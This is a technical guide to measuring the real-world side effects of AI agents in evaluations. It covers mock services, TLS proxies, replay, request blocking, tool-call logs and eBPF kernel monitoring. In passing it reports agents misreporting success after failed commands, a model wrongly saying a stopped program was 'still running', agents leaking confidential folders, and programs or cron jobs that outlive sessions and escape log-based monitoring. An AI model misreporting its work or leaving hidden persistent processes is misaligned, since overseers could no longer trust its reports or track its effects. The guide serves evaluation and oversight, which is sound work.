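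Test modes can also differ from live services in how they handle failed deliveries. Stripe sends webhooks in both modes. A webhook is a message that a service sends to another system when something changes, for example to tell a company's accounting software that a customer has paid. If the receiving system doesn't respond, Stripe keeps trying for up to three days in live mode, but makes only three further attempts over a few hours in test mode. An evaluator testing what happens after a long outage at the receiving end would therefore get different results in the two modes.

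Similarly, an evaluator can use the fraud cards to see how an agent reacts when Stripe blocks a payment, but not to find out whether Stripe would have blocked that payment in real life. That depends on the customer's card, the company's history and Stripe's risk models.

For email, an evaluator can use a mail-capture server such as Mailpit, a free program that accepts messages like an ordinary mail server but stores them instead of delivering them. People can read the messages in a browser, and other programs can retrieve them. The evaluator gets the text, recipients and exact number of messages, including any sent to the wrong address, which a test inbox would not receive.

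A capture server records only mail routed to it. If the agent sends email through a provider's web interface, the evaluator has to redirect those requests as well or mock the interface. Storing a message also doesn't show whether it would have reached the recipient, gone to spam or bounced. Amazon's email service offers test addresses that imitate a successful delivery, a bounce, a spam complaint or an out-of-office reply. An evaluator could put these addresses in the agent's contact list to see how the agent handles the responses.

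Evaluators can also combine local services with a live one. In their joint 2026 tests of whether AI agents leak data, Singapore and Korea ran most of the services locally but connected the agents to a real Slack workspace. In a setup like this, Slack's own software determines whether a message is valid and who can see it, so the test doesn't rely on a mock to reproduce those rules correctly. If the testers control every account in the workspace, a leaked file reaches nobody else.

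With a live connection, the evaluator loses direct access to that service's database. To find out what the agent did in Slack, the evaluator has to read the message history, which may omit deleted messages, or an audit log. The evaluator also has to clean up the workspace between runs, since Slack offers no quick way to restore a snapshot. A live connection therefore makes the most sense for the service whose behaviour matters most to the test and is hardest to copy.

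### What mocks leave out

Most of what mocks omit happens after the service accepts a write. For example, when an agent shares a folder in Google Drive, the real service may email the people who now have access, while a mock may only add a row to a permissions table. The agent requested the new permission, and the emails are downstream effects. In the invoice run, if the mocks of the three services sent no receipts, they would record four of the six effects, a recall of 67%. They would record the second charge and the chat post but miss the second receipt, which is also unwanted.

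Webhooks can produce longer chains of effects. Suppose the payment processor sends a webhook to the company's order system after each successful charge, and the order system ships a product in response. The duplicate charge could cause a second shipment. A test with a mock processor that sends no webhooks would show the extra charge but not the second shipment.

Links between services are missing for a similar reason. Li and colleagues run each mock as a separate process that shares no data with the others. A real Google Calendar invitation can appear in the recipient's email, but the mock mail database won't change unless someone has programmed that connection. The missing links matter most for tasks that span several services. In *CLAWSBENCH*, these tasks had an unsafe rate about 10 percentage points higher than single-service tasks, though they may simply have been more complicated.

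Mocks also tend to be faster and more reliable than real services. Those in *CLAWSBENCH* omit delays, rate limits and simultaneous changes by other users. An agent whose requests always succeed immediately has little reason to retry them, so the first duplicate charge in the invoice example might never occur. The evaluator can add rate limits, as Pysklo and colleagues did, and can make a mock time out after it completes a write.

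Some effects develop only after the test ends. In one of Li and colleagues' mocks, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to clean up an inbox once and created at least 23 permanent mail filters. The diff can list the filters but not show their effects on later mail, because no new mail arrives during the test. To measure the damage, the evaluator would have to send the mock a week's worth of ordinary mail and count the messages the filters moved or hid.

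| Missing from the mock | Likely error in the count | Can the evaluator add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic notifications | Too low | Yes, with a rule for each kind of write |
| Webhooks and links between services | Too low | Yes, if the receiving systems also have mocks |
| Timeouts and rate limits | Too low, because agents retry less | Yes, by making chosen requests fail or wait |
| Fraud checks | Too high, if the real service would block the write | Partly, since the provider's rules are secret |
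| Human recipients | Too low | Partly, with scripted or simulated replies |

Human recipients are the hardest to replace with a mock. A customer who sees two charges might email the company, call the bank or do nothing. A script can send a complaint after every duplicate charge, and a language model can write more varied ones, but neither shows how often real customers would complain. Simulated replies are therefore useful for testing how the agent responds to a complaint, but not for estimating how many people its mistakes would upset.

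Despite these gaps, a mock is usually the best place to start, because it allows tests that would be unacceptable on a live account. In one *CLAWSBENCH* task, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, running in Google's own harness with the service guides, shared a folder of confidential contracts with outside contacts in all 10 of its runs, which would have been 10 data leaks on a real account. The mocks also let Li and colleagues repeat the task from the same starting data as often as they liked and grade every run with a program that checked the database.

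The evaluator can also narrow the gaps by testing effects the way Li and colleagues tested replies. Before building the mock, the evaluator performs each important kind of write once on a live account, using recipients they control, then waits a day and notes every email, alert and webhook that follows. The evaluator adds each of these to the mock as a rule, along with the account setting that triggers it. In the invoice example, one small payment to the evaluator's own test customer would reveal the automatic receipt.

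## Recording, replaying and blocking network traffic

An evaluator has to build a mock before the test starts, which isn't practical when the agent can open any website. The evaluator can instead use the real websites and record the traffic between them and the agent, replay the saved responses in a later run, or let most requests through and block the few that would have consequences. All three methods depend on reading the requests, nearly all of which are encrypted.

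### Reading encrypted traffic

Websites encrypt traffic with a protocol called TLS, so someone who only monitors the network can see which server the agent contacts and how much data it sends, but can't tell a card charge from a page load. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) solves this with a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the server and has separate encrypted connections to each. The proxy decrypts each request, records or changes it, encrypts it again and sends it on. It handles responses the same way.

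TLS normally prevents a proxy from impersonating a website, because a browser checks that the website's certificate comes from an authority it trusts. Kara and colleagues therefore installed the certificate authority of their proxy, a free program named mitmproxy, as a trusted authority inside the sandbox. The proxy can then present a certificate for any website, and the agent's software accepts it.

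The traffic also has to pass through the proxy. Kara and colleagues describe three ways to arrange this: environment variables that point Python programs to the proxy, a proxy setting in the software that controls the browser, and Linux firewall rules that redirect all of the machine's traffic. They didn't use the firewall rules in their experiments, but these are the safest choice for counting effects because a program can ignore an environment variable. If the script in the invoice run ignored it, its chat post would bypass the proxy and go unrecorded. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and won't connect through a proxy, so the evaluator should check that every tool still works before the first run. Tools that run outside the sandbox need their own proxy.

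Kara and colleagues built *WAREX* to test how agents cope with faults. Their proxy delayed pages or replaced them with error messages, which caused agents on three existing benchmarks to complete far fewer tasks. An evaluator who counts effects can use the same kind of proxy to reproduce the timeout in the invoice run. The proxy passes the charge to the payment processor's test mode, waits until the processor has carried it out, and then withholds the response.

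Recording inside the browser doesn't require a special certificate. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on live websites, uses Chrome's debugging interface to record requests before the browser encrypts them. It is a different benchmark from *CLAWSBENCH*, which uses mocks. A browser recording omits anything that other programs send, so *ClawBench* prevents agents from running commands such as curl and Python that could reach the network directly. This restriction works for tasks like ordering food on a website, but not for tasks that require the agent to write and run code.

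### What a recorded exchange contains

TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench*, a guide to the benchmark's code, lists seven fields for each recorded request. The table shows what those fields would contain for the second charge in the invoice run if the agent had made it through a web page.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 14:03:22 |
| Address | The payment processor's address for new charges |
| Method | POST |
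| Headers | Data format, login token, any idempotency key |
| Body | $40, customer number, invoice number |
| Query parameters | None |
| Resource type | A request from a script on the page |

An HTTP request's method indicates what kind of request it is. By convention, GET retrieves data, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE create, change or remove it. Counting requests that use these four methods can miscount external effects, because services don't always follow the convention.

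None of the seven fields holds the server's response, so a log in this format can show that the browser sent a charge but not whether the processor accepted it. To count the writes that were carried out, an evaluator should also save the response's status code and body, which may contain the number of the new charge. A proxy can record both the request and the response. But when no response arrives, as with the first charge in the invoice run, even a perfect recording doesn't show whether the server carried out the write.

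Recordings also contain passwords, login tokens and card numbers, so the evaluator should guard the files as carefully as the accounts themselves.

### Replaying saved responses

An evaluator with recorded exchanges can disconnect the network and answer the agent's requests from the saved responses. The main difficulty is matching each request to the right response. Two visits to the same page rarely produce identical requests, because each may contain the current time or a session token, a random string that identifies one login. If the match had to be exact, no saved response would be found and the page would fail to load.

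Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *WEBLICA*, automated the matching to train web agents on saved copies of real websites. An agent browsed a site while their software recorded the traffic. They then played the recording back and noted which requests had no match. They compared each of these with similar recorded requests to find which parts had changed between visits. From these differences, the software produced rules for each site that strip the changing parts from addresses, headers and bodies before comparing requests. If there is still no exact match, the software tries progressively looser ones. For requests that don't affect the task, such as visitor statistics, it returns invented responses.

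Kar and colleagues checked the rules with the network completely cut off and kept only the recordings in which an agent could still finish its task. This left 15,600 saved environments.

A saved page is a good substitute for a live one if the agent only needs to read it. A saved response to a write is much less useful, because a service's response depends on both the request and the data the service holds at that moment. When the agent later sends a new request, a live service would respond based on that request and its current data, but replay can return only the saved response. The request also never reaches the service, so it doesn't change the service's data.

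Suppose an evaluator has recorded one successful $40 charge and then replays it to a new agent.

| The agent's new request | What a live service would do | What replay returns |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the charge with the same idempotency key | Make no new charge | The saved success message |
| Repeats the charge without a key | Charge the card again | The saved success message |
| Charges $400 instead of $40 | Charge $400 or decline it | No match, or the saved $40 response if the matching is loose |
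| Lists the charges afterwards | Include the new charge | The list from the time of the recording |

Replay can't distinguish the first two rows, although only one of them is a double charge. Automatic rules can make this worse by stripping idempotency keys, which look like session tokens because they are random and change between runs. This removes the evidence that separates the two cases, so the evaluator should keep every original request alongside the simplified version.

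The case in the last row can change what the agent does. If the saved list dates from before the charge, an agent that checks its work will find no payment and may try again. The log would then contain a retry that would not have happened with a live service.

Kar and colleagues acknowledge that their saved sites are static snapshots, so tasks with changing data are hard to obtain from them. For those tasks, they had a coding agent write small artificial websites that store values such as the contents of a cart. An evaluator can combine the two methods by serving ordinary pages from a recording and sending all writes to a stateful mock.

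### Blocking the final request

*ClawBench*, released in April 2026, tests agents on live websites. Its 153 everyday tasks span 144 sites and include ordering food, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A human annotator first completed each task and marked the final request, the one that would place the order or submit the application. The annotator's rule for identifying that request specifies its address and method, and sometimes values that its body must contain.

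During a run, the software compares each request from the browser with the rule. If a request matches, the software saves it, blocks it before it leaves the browser and stops the agent. All other requests go to the live site. Zhang and colleagues report that, in the human reference runs, the software caught every marked request that the annotators reached and blocked no page navigation by mistake. They also tested eight models from 2025 and early 2026. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks.

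Interception lets an evaluator observe how an agent behaves on real websites that are hard to copy, including how it handles their bot checks and awkward forms. But the run ends when a request is blocked, so the evaluator can't see what the agent would have done next. In the invoice run, a rule blocking charges would have recorded the first attempted charge but not the retry, the email or the chat post that followed.

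A blocked request may also be the wrong one. The project later released a second set of 130 tasks, in which a language model checks whether the blocked request does what the instruction asked. NAIL Group's *ClawBench* (2026), the page for the installable version, gives early results for GLM-5.1, which triggered the block in 48.5% of tasks but passed both checks in only 18.5%. In the other 30% of tasks, the request was blocked but failed the language model's check. Some of those requests might have bought the wrong item or sent the wrong message, so they matter when counting unwanted effects.

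Others may not have been final requests. In one of the original tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a cleanser and a serum from Soko Glam, a skincare shop. It put both in the cart, opened the checkout page and started typing the delivery address. Before it finished, the page sent a "proposal" request to Shopify, the company whose software runs the checkout. The address, city and phone number were empty, but the request matched the rule for a completed order. A count of blocked requests would have included an order that the agent had not placed.

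Zhang and colleagues present this run as one in which the agent never committed to the purchase. The false match may have caused that failure. The software is supposed to stop the agent when a request matches, and the run lasted only 173 seconds, too short to reach either the 30-minute limit or the five-minute inactivity limit. A rule that also required a non-empty address would have let the agent continue.

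### How far write methods overcount

Agents triggered the block in 111 of the 1,224 runs, or 9.1%. Zhang and colleagues also examined the other 177,687 requests that used POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE, about 145 per run.

| Kind of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising by other companies | 57.1% | 101,500 |
| Bot checks, and queries that only read data | 41.5% | 73,700 |
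| Logins | 0.7% | 1,200 |
| Carts and session data | 0.2% | 400 |
| Form validation | 0.2% | 400 |
| Possible commitments | 0.26% | 464 |

The 464 possible commitments contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". Zhang and colleagues inspected them by hand and found checkout proposals like Soko Glam's, requests that load a payment form, and previews of price quotes. They concluded that none had committed the user to anything irreversible.

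Counting write methods would therefore have greatly overstated the number of commitments. Even if all 464 had been real commitments, along with one blocked request in each of the 111 runs, that would make only 575 among almost 178,000 requests, so the count would be about 309 times too high. If none of the 464 was a commitment, it would be at least 1,600 times too high.

Much of the excess comes from the way web pages work. A page may report each click to several advertising companies and may use POST to fetch data. GraphQL, a common system for querying web services, often sends reads and writes to the same address with the same method. People who did the *ClawBench* tasks by hand generated a median of 777 requests of all kinds per task, compared with 710 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that calls a provider's programming interface directly produces far less of this background traffic. In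 the invoice run, all four requests that used a write method were attempts to change something.

Checking only for requests that use write methods, such as POST, can also miss effects. Opening a link in an email may confirm or cancel a subscription, even though the browser sends only a GET request. Chat applications often send messages over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open after one initial request and carries many messages. A log with one line per HTTP request may show the connection but none of the messages.

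### Whether anything irreversible got through

Zhang and colleagues claim only that the block protects against the marked request in each task, not that it makes other browsing free of consequences. They also say they left out tasks whose effects they couldn't control through a single request. Their audit would support the stronger conclusion that nothing irreversible got through only if they had inspected by hand every request that could have done harm, but they inspected only those containing suspicious words. A request that sends a message to a landlord, for example, could go to a web address ending in "contact" and contain none of those words.

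Irreversibility is also a narrower criterion than the one used in an effect ledger. Logging in creates a session on the server and may trigger a security email. Adding a ticket to a cart can hold a seat that another customer wanted. NAIL Group says that agents normally register a new account during the run if a task needs one, using an invented person's details and a disposable email address. Those accounts stay in the company's database after the test unless somebody deletes them. Even tracking events add records that the evaluator can't remove, and enough runs could distort a small shop's visitor statistics.

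It is harder to tell how the project guards against purchases, because its descriptions conflict. TIGER-AI-Lab advises task writers not to block purchases, subscriptions or donations, since the agent has no valid card. These tasks get a rule that can never match. NAIL Group's page shows such a rule for an Uber Eats order, but also says that the software would intercept that order and blocks purchases by default. According to the instructions for grading runs, the agent should try the fake card and the payment should fail.

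If the rule can't match the purchase request, the request goes to the live shop, and the sale fails only because the card doesn't work. The shop and its payment processor may still record a declined payment. A shop that lets customers pay on delivery might accept the order.

The published success rates correspond to 215 successful runs across the eight models, but only 111 runs triggered the block, so at least 104 runs succeeded without triggering it. Some of these agents may have stopped at a phone-verification step, which the grading rules allow, and others may have tried to pay with the fake card. The paper doesn't give the number of runs in either group.

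Even a request that matched the rule may not have been blocked. Qwen 3.5 had to get car insurance quotes from Insurify, a comparison website. Zhang and colleagues report that its final request matched the rule, but also that the agent went on to a page of quotes from different insurers. Such a page normally needs a response from the server, so the request may have reached Insurify with the invented customer's contact details, although the paper doesn't say so.

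A rule for one website also offers no protection on another. In a task to apply for a flat through Zillow, GLM-5 couldn't get past the site's bot check, so it moved to another rental site, Viewit. In the detailed account of this run, it reached only the search box and submitted nothing. Elsewhere, the paper lists a Zillow application that became a contact message on Viewit. This may have been another model's run, or one of the two descriptions may be wrong. The paper doesn't report whether the software blocked the message, but the rule covered an address on Zillow, so it would not have matched a message on Viewit. If an agent did send one, it probably arrived.

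Agents also switched websites in other tasks, for example going to DoorDash when they should have used Uber Eats. An evaluator could prevent harm on unexpected sites by blocking all requests that use write methods, except those on an approved list. The evaluator would have to sort the requests first to make that list, because without a careful one, the block would also stop bot checks and read queries that pages need in order to load.

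### Sorting the requests

A useful classification divides requests into three groups. A read leaves the service's data unchanged, apart from its ordinary access logs. An incidental write is a by-product of using the service, such as a tracking event, a login session or an item in a cart. A committing write makes a lasting change that somebody might notice or have to undo, such as a payment, message, public post or new account.

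In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) filtered recorded requests to help a language model judge whether agents had completed web tasks. Their rules keep only requests to the task's own part of a website, remove random or irrelevant fields, put the remaining data into a standard format and discard invalid entries. The model also received the agent's actions and the final screenshot. Its verdicts matched human ones 91.2% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method using the same model.

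The cleaning rules are useful for counting effects, but the restriction to one website is not. It would discard the message on Viewit, and also any charge that goes straight from the browser to a payment processor. An evaluator should instead keep all the requests and label them, in seven steps:

1. Record two reference sessions. In one, open the websites and do nothing, to collect background traffic. In the other, complete the task by hand on an account created for the test, and note which request produces each effect.
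2. Group similar requests. Ignore timestamps and session tokens when comparing them, but keep the originals and any idempotency keys. Count repeated requests separately, because each may have its own effect.
3. Label the background traffic. Known tracking services go with the incidental writes. Bot checks belong there too, since they usually update a session. Keep both in the file in case a label turns out to be wrong.
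4. Find out what each remaining request does. A GraphQL request that changes data normally contains the word "mutation", but some sites send only a code for a stored query, which the evaluator has to look up or test. Include GET requests and WebSocket messages in this step.
5. Test the unclear groups. On the test account, note the relevant data, send one request and look at the data again. Wait long enough for late emails. No change suggests a read, a change to the cart or session an incidental write, and a new order or message a committing write.
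6. Use the responses to mark each committing write as accepted, rejected or unknown. A success code may mean only that the service has queued the request, so confirm important writes with a read-back.
7. Read some of the supposedly harmless requests by hand. Include at least one from every website the agent visited, especially those the task didn't mention.

Here is the result for the invoice run, assuming that all the tools use the proxy and that the agent also looks up the invoice and renews a login.

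| Recorded request | Method | Group | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the invoice | GET | Read | Success |
| Renew the login | POST | Incidental write | Success |
| First $40 charge | POST | Committing write | None |
| Second $40 charge | POST | Committing write | Success |
| Confirmation email | POST | Committing write | Success |
| Team-chat post | POST | Committing write | Success |

Counting the requests that use write methods gives five effects. Sorting the requests removes the login and leaves four that would commit a change, but the responses confirm only three of them. The evaluator has to check the processor's list of charges to find out whether the first charge went through. The recording also lacks the processor's two automatic receipts.

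## Reading tool-call logs and the system activity beneath them

A traffic recording lists the requests that left a machine, but not which of the agent's actions caused them. The tool-call log lists the actions. Most agent software keeps one, so it is often the only record available to someone judging another team's run. Counts based on it can be wrong because some requests never get an entry and some entries describe an action that the computer did not carry out as written.

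### What one entry proves

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used standard for recording what software does, define the fields of a tool-call entry. The table shows their values for the command that posted to the team chat in the invoice run.

| Field | Example | What it tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | execute_tool | This is a tool call |
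| Tool name | bash | The agent used the command line |
| Call ID | call_17 | Which reply belongs to which request |
| Arguments | python announce.py | The text the agent asked the computer to run |
| Result | done | The text that came back |
| Error type | (empty) | The harness noticed no error |

The entry proves that the agent asked for a command and received a reply, but not that the chat service posted anything. The script printed "done", and a badly written script would print that even if the service had rejected the message. The entry for the first charge has the opposite problem, since it contains a timeout and no result although the customer paid.

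Many logs record less than this. OpenTelemetry makes the arguments and the result optional because they may contain sensitive information. Without them, the entry shows only that the agent ran some command without an error, so the chat post looks the same as a file listing. An evaluator has to turn on both fields before the first run.

### Activity that gets no entry

A log has one entry per tool call, however many requests the call produces. If the script in the invoice run had emailed 300 customers instead of posting one chat message, its entry could have looked the same.

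The evaluator can sometimes recover the script's code from the log. If the agent wrote the file with a tool, the code is in the arguments of an earlier entry, even though the agent later deleted the file. The evaluator can then tell that the script was meant to post in the chat, but may not be able to count the posts, because their number can depend on data that the script read or on how often it retried. If the agent downloaded the script, the log may not contain the code at all.

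*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the logs of six developers who work with coding agents. Of 91,469 tool calls, 52,953 were shell calls, meaning commands typed into the command line. Among the 39,985 shell calls sorted by purpose, 42% used tools for running web services, such as code hosting, databases and remote servers. About 14% used programs such as ssh that work on another computer, where a local log records none of the activity.

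Other activity happens outside the agent's main sequence of calls. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a run can include parallel branches and sub-agents, which the main agent starts to do part of the work. If a sub-agent keeps its own log, the main log may show only that the sub-agent started and what it reported back.

Programs can also keep running after the call that started them ends, or stop without the agent noticing. In tests of Codex on Windows, Yang, Yang and colleagues started a program that kept running after the session had ended. They also ran one that Codex stopped after 10 to 14 seconds, but the agent reported that it was "still running". In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a background program started by a sub-agent stopped within seconds, when the sub-agent finished, without any notice. An evaluator who reads only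 the log could therefore miss effects from the first program and count effects from the other two that never happened.

Scheduled jobs cause the largest gaps. An agent can add a task to cron, the standard scheduler on Linux, with one command. If the task sends an email every hour, that one logged command results in 24 emails a day.

### Changed and silent calls

Even when a command has its own entry in the log, the computer may run a different command. A command passes through several programs on its way from the agent to its target, and each may interpret quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks differently. For example, a JavaScript command to print the word "test" can lose its quotation marks and become a command to print a variable named test.

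*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as "changed" if the receiver executes a different action from the one specified in the call's text. A changed call is "silent" if the reply to the agent contains no error flag and no message about a problem with syntax or quotation marks.

To measure how often this happens, they took 47,828 shell calls from a company's work with Claude Code and Codex on Windows. They sent each call through the same steps again, but replaced the final program with one that only reported what it received, so no old command ran twice. They focused on 11,982 calls whose text put them at risk, for example because it was long or contained backslashes. 1,199 of these changed, or 10.0% of the at-risk calls and 2.5% of all calls. The table adds results from other harnesses and from Linux.

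| Deployment | Calls tested | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Bash on Windows | 7,491 at risk | 902 (12.0%) |
| Claude Code, PowerShell on Windows | 2,407 at risk | 125 (5.2%) |
| Codex, PowerShell on Windows | 2,084 at risk | 172 (8.3%) |
| Qwen Code, cmd.exe on Windows | 31 with several lines | 30 (97%) |
| Terminus-2 and a variant, typing into Bash on Linux | 245 batches with a tab or certain exclamation marks | 186 (76%) |
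| Codex, Bash on Linux | 161,214 of all kinds | 0 |

The rates are not comparable across all rows because the last three use different selections of calls. A Linux harness that passes the command directly to Bash changed nothing, so evaluators with that setup can mostly ignore the problem. Evaluators who use Windows, or a harness that types commands into a terminal, need to check for it.

The share of changed calls that produce no reported error depends on the kind of change. Claude Code's Bash tool on Windows merged pairs of backslashes in 663 calls that then ran, and 535 of these (80.7%) produced no reported error. It also cut off 11 very long commands, all of which failed visibly.

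If a tool call is altered before it runs, a log of the original call can lead to a wrong count of writes, or to a correct count but a wrong description of what was written. Qwen Code's multi-line commands ran as empty programs, so any writes in them never happened. In another test, 13 models each tried three times to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the harness started PowerShell in a way that altered it, and only 1 of the 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 of the runs, the agent reported success anyway.

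Tools that don't use the command line can have the same fault. Yang and colleagues sent awkward test values through 22 servers that offer tools over the Model Context Protocol, and 10 of the servers changed at least one value. One server, which fetches web pages, changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success.

### Commands that wait for an answer

Many commands prompt for input before they act, for example to confirm that some files should be deleted. When an agent runs them, nobody is there to answer. Some harnesses leave the command's input open, so the command waits until it reaches a time limit. Others close the input, and the command may then exit, use a default answer or skip the action.

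In *RECEIPT*, Yang and colleagues found 1,345 calls waiting for input across 89,047 public agent runs. Of these, 616 were in tools for operating web services, mostly package managers and the version-control program git. The runs contained more than 2.3 million shell calls, so fewer than one in 1,700 was waiting. That rate understates how often programs prompted for input, because a program whose input is closed may exit without a visible wait.

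For the production sessions, the researchers counted shell calls that hit a time limit instead of counting questions. The harness ended 81 of the 52,953 calls this way, and at least 27 of those were loops the agent had written to wait for unfinished work. Agents also ran 2,910 commands just to check whether a process was still running. In each case, the log lacked information the agent needed, and an evaluator who reads the log later won't find it there either.

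Closed input is a bigger problem for counting because the log entry can look like a success even when the command failed to do its job. The researchers closed the input and ran 156 commands that normally ask a question. Eighteen (11.5%) reported success without doing what they were supposed to, including a Docker command for deleting unused data that deleted nothing. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally request. These rates apply only to commands that ask questions, but seven of the eight harnesses tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

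In an open terminal, a running program can take an agent's next command as input. In one test, an agent started a script to update a database and queued a second command to change folders. The script stopped to ask a question, took the folder command as the answer, and rebuilt the database. Someone reading the list of commands would see a routine update followed by a harmless change of folder.

### Recording activity in the kernel

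A more independent record comes from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs normally have to go through the kernel to start another program, open a file or connect to a server, whether or not the agent's software logs anything.

On Linux, eBPF lets an administrator load small monitoring programs into the kernel. Each one attaches to a type of event, such as a program starting, and runs whenever that event occurs. Before loading one, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. In the invoice run, eBPF could record that the command line started Python, which opened the script and connected to the chat service.

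Recording every event as it happens works better than checking at intervals. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) tested a monitor that takes repeated snapshots of the running programs. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, the monitor detected 18 of 30 programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds. With a snapshot every half second, it detected none of those and only 13 of 30 programs that ran for about a quarter of a second. A script that sends one chat message could easily finish between two snapshots.

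A program missing from the record can also lead to a false accusation. Wong and Chen match a command in the log to a running program only if exactly one program fits. When they removed the correct program from the record and left a similar one, their method could link the command to the similar one.

### Three eBPF monitors

To count an agent's effects, an evaluator has to separate the agent's activity from everything else on the machine. Three recent tools do this differently. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) matches system events to the model's replies. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes it on to the programs, files and connections that follow. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar label but applies it only to programs and files.

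| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it captures | Model traffic, programs, files, network connections | The same, plus data sent and received over connections | Programs starting and ending; file reads, writes and renames |
| How it links activity to a request | Family tree of programs, closeness in time, matching text | Label from the request, carried by programs, files and connections | Mark shows a link to the agent, but not to a particular request |
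| Added running time | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |

AgentSight reads the traffic between the agent and its model without a proxy by attaching to the encryption library at the point where the text is still readable. It links the model's reply to later events by tracking which program started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and matching file names, addresses or commands that appear in both. A second language model reviews the result for suspicious behaviour.

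These clues work well for the invoice script, which starts immediately and descends from the agent's own process. They work poorly for a scheduled job, which is started by the scheduler rather than the agent's process and may run hours after the model's reply.

AgentLoupe addresses that case by labelling files. When a labelled program writes a file, the label passes to the file and then to any program that later opens it. When Bao and colleagues had an agent install a cron job that opened a connection to an attacker, AgentLoupe traced the connection back through the script to the original request. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would have missed this link, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

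Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a settings file that many programs read, unrelated activity may get the agent's label. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent request, but Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread. Until somebody does, an evaluator should use the labels to find candidate effects and check each one before counting it.

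Agent-Warden also follows activity through files. In one test, an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an unrelated program later read it. Cui and colleagues ran this test 30 times for each combination of two tool versions and two processor types, and Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain every time. It doesn't record network connections, so it can't detect an external effect by itself. It also misses some faster ways of reading and writing files, and its marks disappear when the machine restarts. When a marked program ends, its parent receives the mark even if the parent used none of the program's output, so the tool can overstate the agent's activity.

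The overheads come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Bao and colleagues provide the closest comparison, having run AgentSight and AgentLoupe on the same three coding tasks. AgentSight added 1.7–4.5% overhead and AgentLoupe added 4.5–8.0%. All of these overheads are small enough for most evaluations. For counting external effects, AgentLoupe's approach fits best when agents can schedule jobs or leave programs running, while AgentSight's simpler approach should be enough when the sandbox shuts down at the end of each run.

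### What the kernel cannot show

A kernel monitor records activity only on its own machine. Wong and Chen note that if a tool runs on a remote server, local records can show the call but not what the server then did. The same is true of calls to payment processors and mail providers. The table shows what each record would contain for the invoice run if all the tools ran on the monitored machine.

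| External effect | Tool-call log | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| First charge | Request and timeout | Connection to the processor |
| Second charge | Request and success | Connection to the processor, perhaps the same one |
| Confirmation email | Request and success | Connection to the mail provider |
| Team-chat post | Command that ran the script | Script's process and its connection to the chat service |
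| Two receipts | Nothing | Nothing |

The kernel record improves the evidence for the chat post, but counting connections is a poor way to count messages. One connection can carry many requests, so a script that posted a hundred messages might appear as a single connection. To count the messages, the evaluator needs their decrypted contents, either from the encryption library or from a proxy.

### Is the log complete enough to count from?

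If none of the agent's tools can run code or commands, a log that passes checks 1 to 4 is enough to count the agent's requests. If any of them can, the evaluator also needs a kernel or traffic record that passes checks 5 to 7. Counting the writes that services carried out always requires check 8.

1. **Contents.** Confirm that every entry has its full arguments and result, and that the logging software hasn't shortened long ones.
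2. **Endings.** List the calls that timed out, moved to the background or have no recorded outcome. Mark their effects as unknown, not as zero.
3. **Coverage.** Collect the logs of all sub-agents and parallel branches. Remove duplicates by call ID, because a resumed session may copy earlier calls into its new log.
4. **Accuracy.** Send each tool some harmless test values that contain quotation marks, backslashes and line breaks, and check what arrives. Find out whether the harness closes the input of commands that ask questions.
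5. **Reach.** Make sure that the monitor covers every place where tools run, including the evaluation process.
6. **Losses.** Check whether the monitor dropped events. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) warns that recording a large set of system calls can lose a considerable part of the log. As a test, run a script that sends exactly 100 requests to a server the evaluator owns, and see whether the records account for all 100.
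7. **Leftovers.** Before shutting the sandbox down, look for scheduled jobs and programs that are still running. If they would survive in real use, keep recording for as long as their effects matter.
8. **Outcomes.** For every request that could have changed something, look for the result in the service's own records.

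## Counting writes whose outcome the agent cannot see

Test services rarely time out on their own, so an evaluator usually has to cause the failure deliberately, a technique called fault injection, to see how an agent handles a write with an unknown outcome. The evaluator counts the results in an effect ledger.

### Why a timeout is ambiguous

A write that times out may have failed, may have taken effect, or may still be on its way. In the invoice example, the processor carried out the charge but the reply got lost. The table shows how many times the customer had paid by each moment of that run, and how many times they would have paid if the request had got lost or arrived late. The times of all events except the second charge are invented.

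| Time | What happens | Lost request | Lost reply (the invoice run) | Delayed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:50 | The agent sends the first charge | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 14:03:20 | The agent gets a timeout | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 14:03:22 | The agent sends the charge again, and it succeeds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 14:04:20 | The delayed request arrives, if there is one | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the agent had listed the customer's charges at 14:03:21, before trying again. If only the reply had been lost, the agent would have found the first charge and could have stopped. If the request had been delayed, the agent would have found no charge and charged the card again, and the customer would have paid twice when the first request went through a minute later.

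The tool-call log shows a timeout followed by a success in every column. An evaluator who counts only successes will count one charge, which is correct only if the first request was lost.

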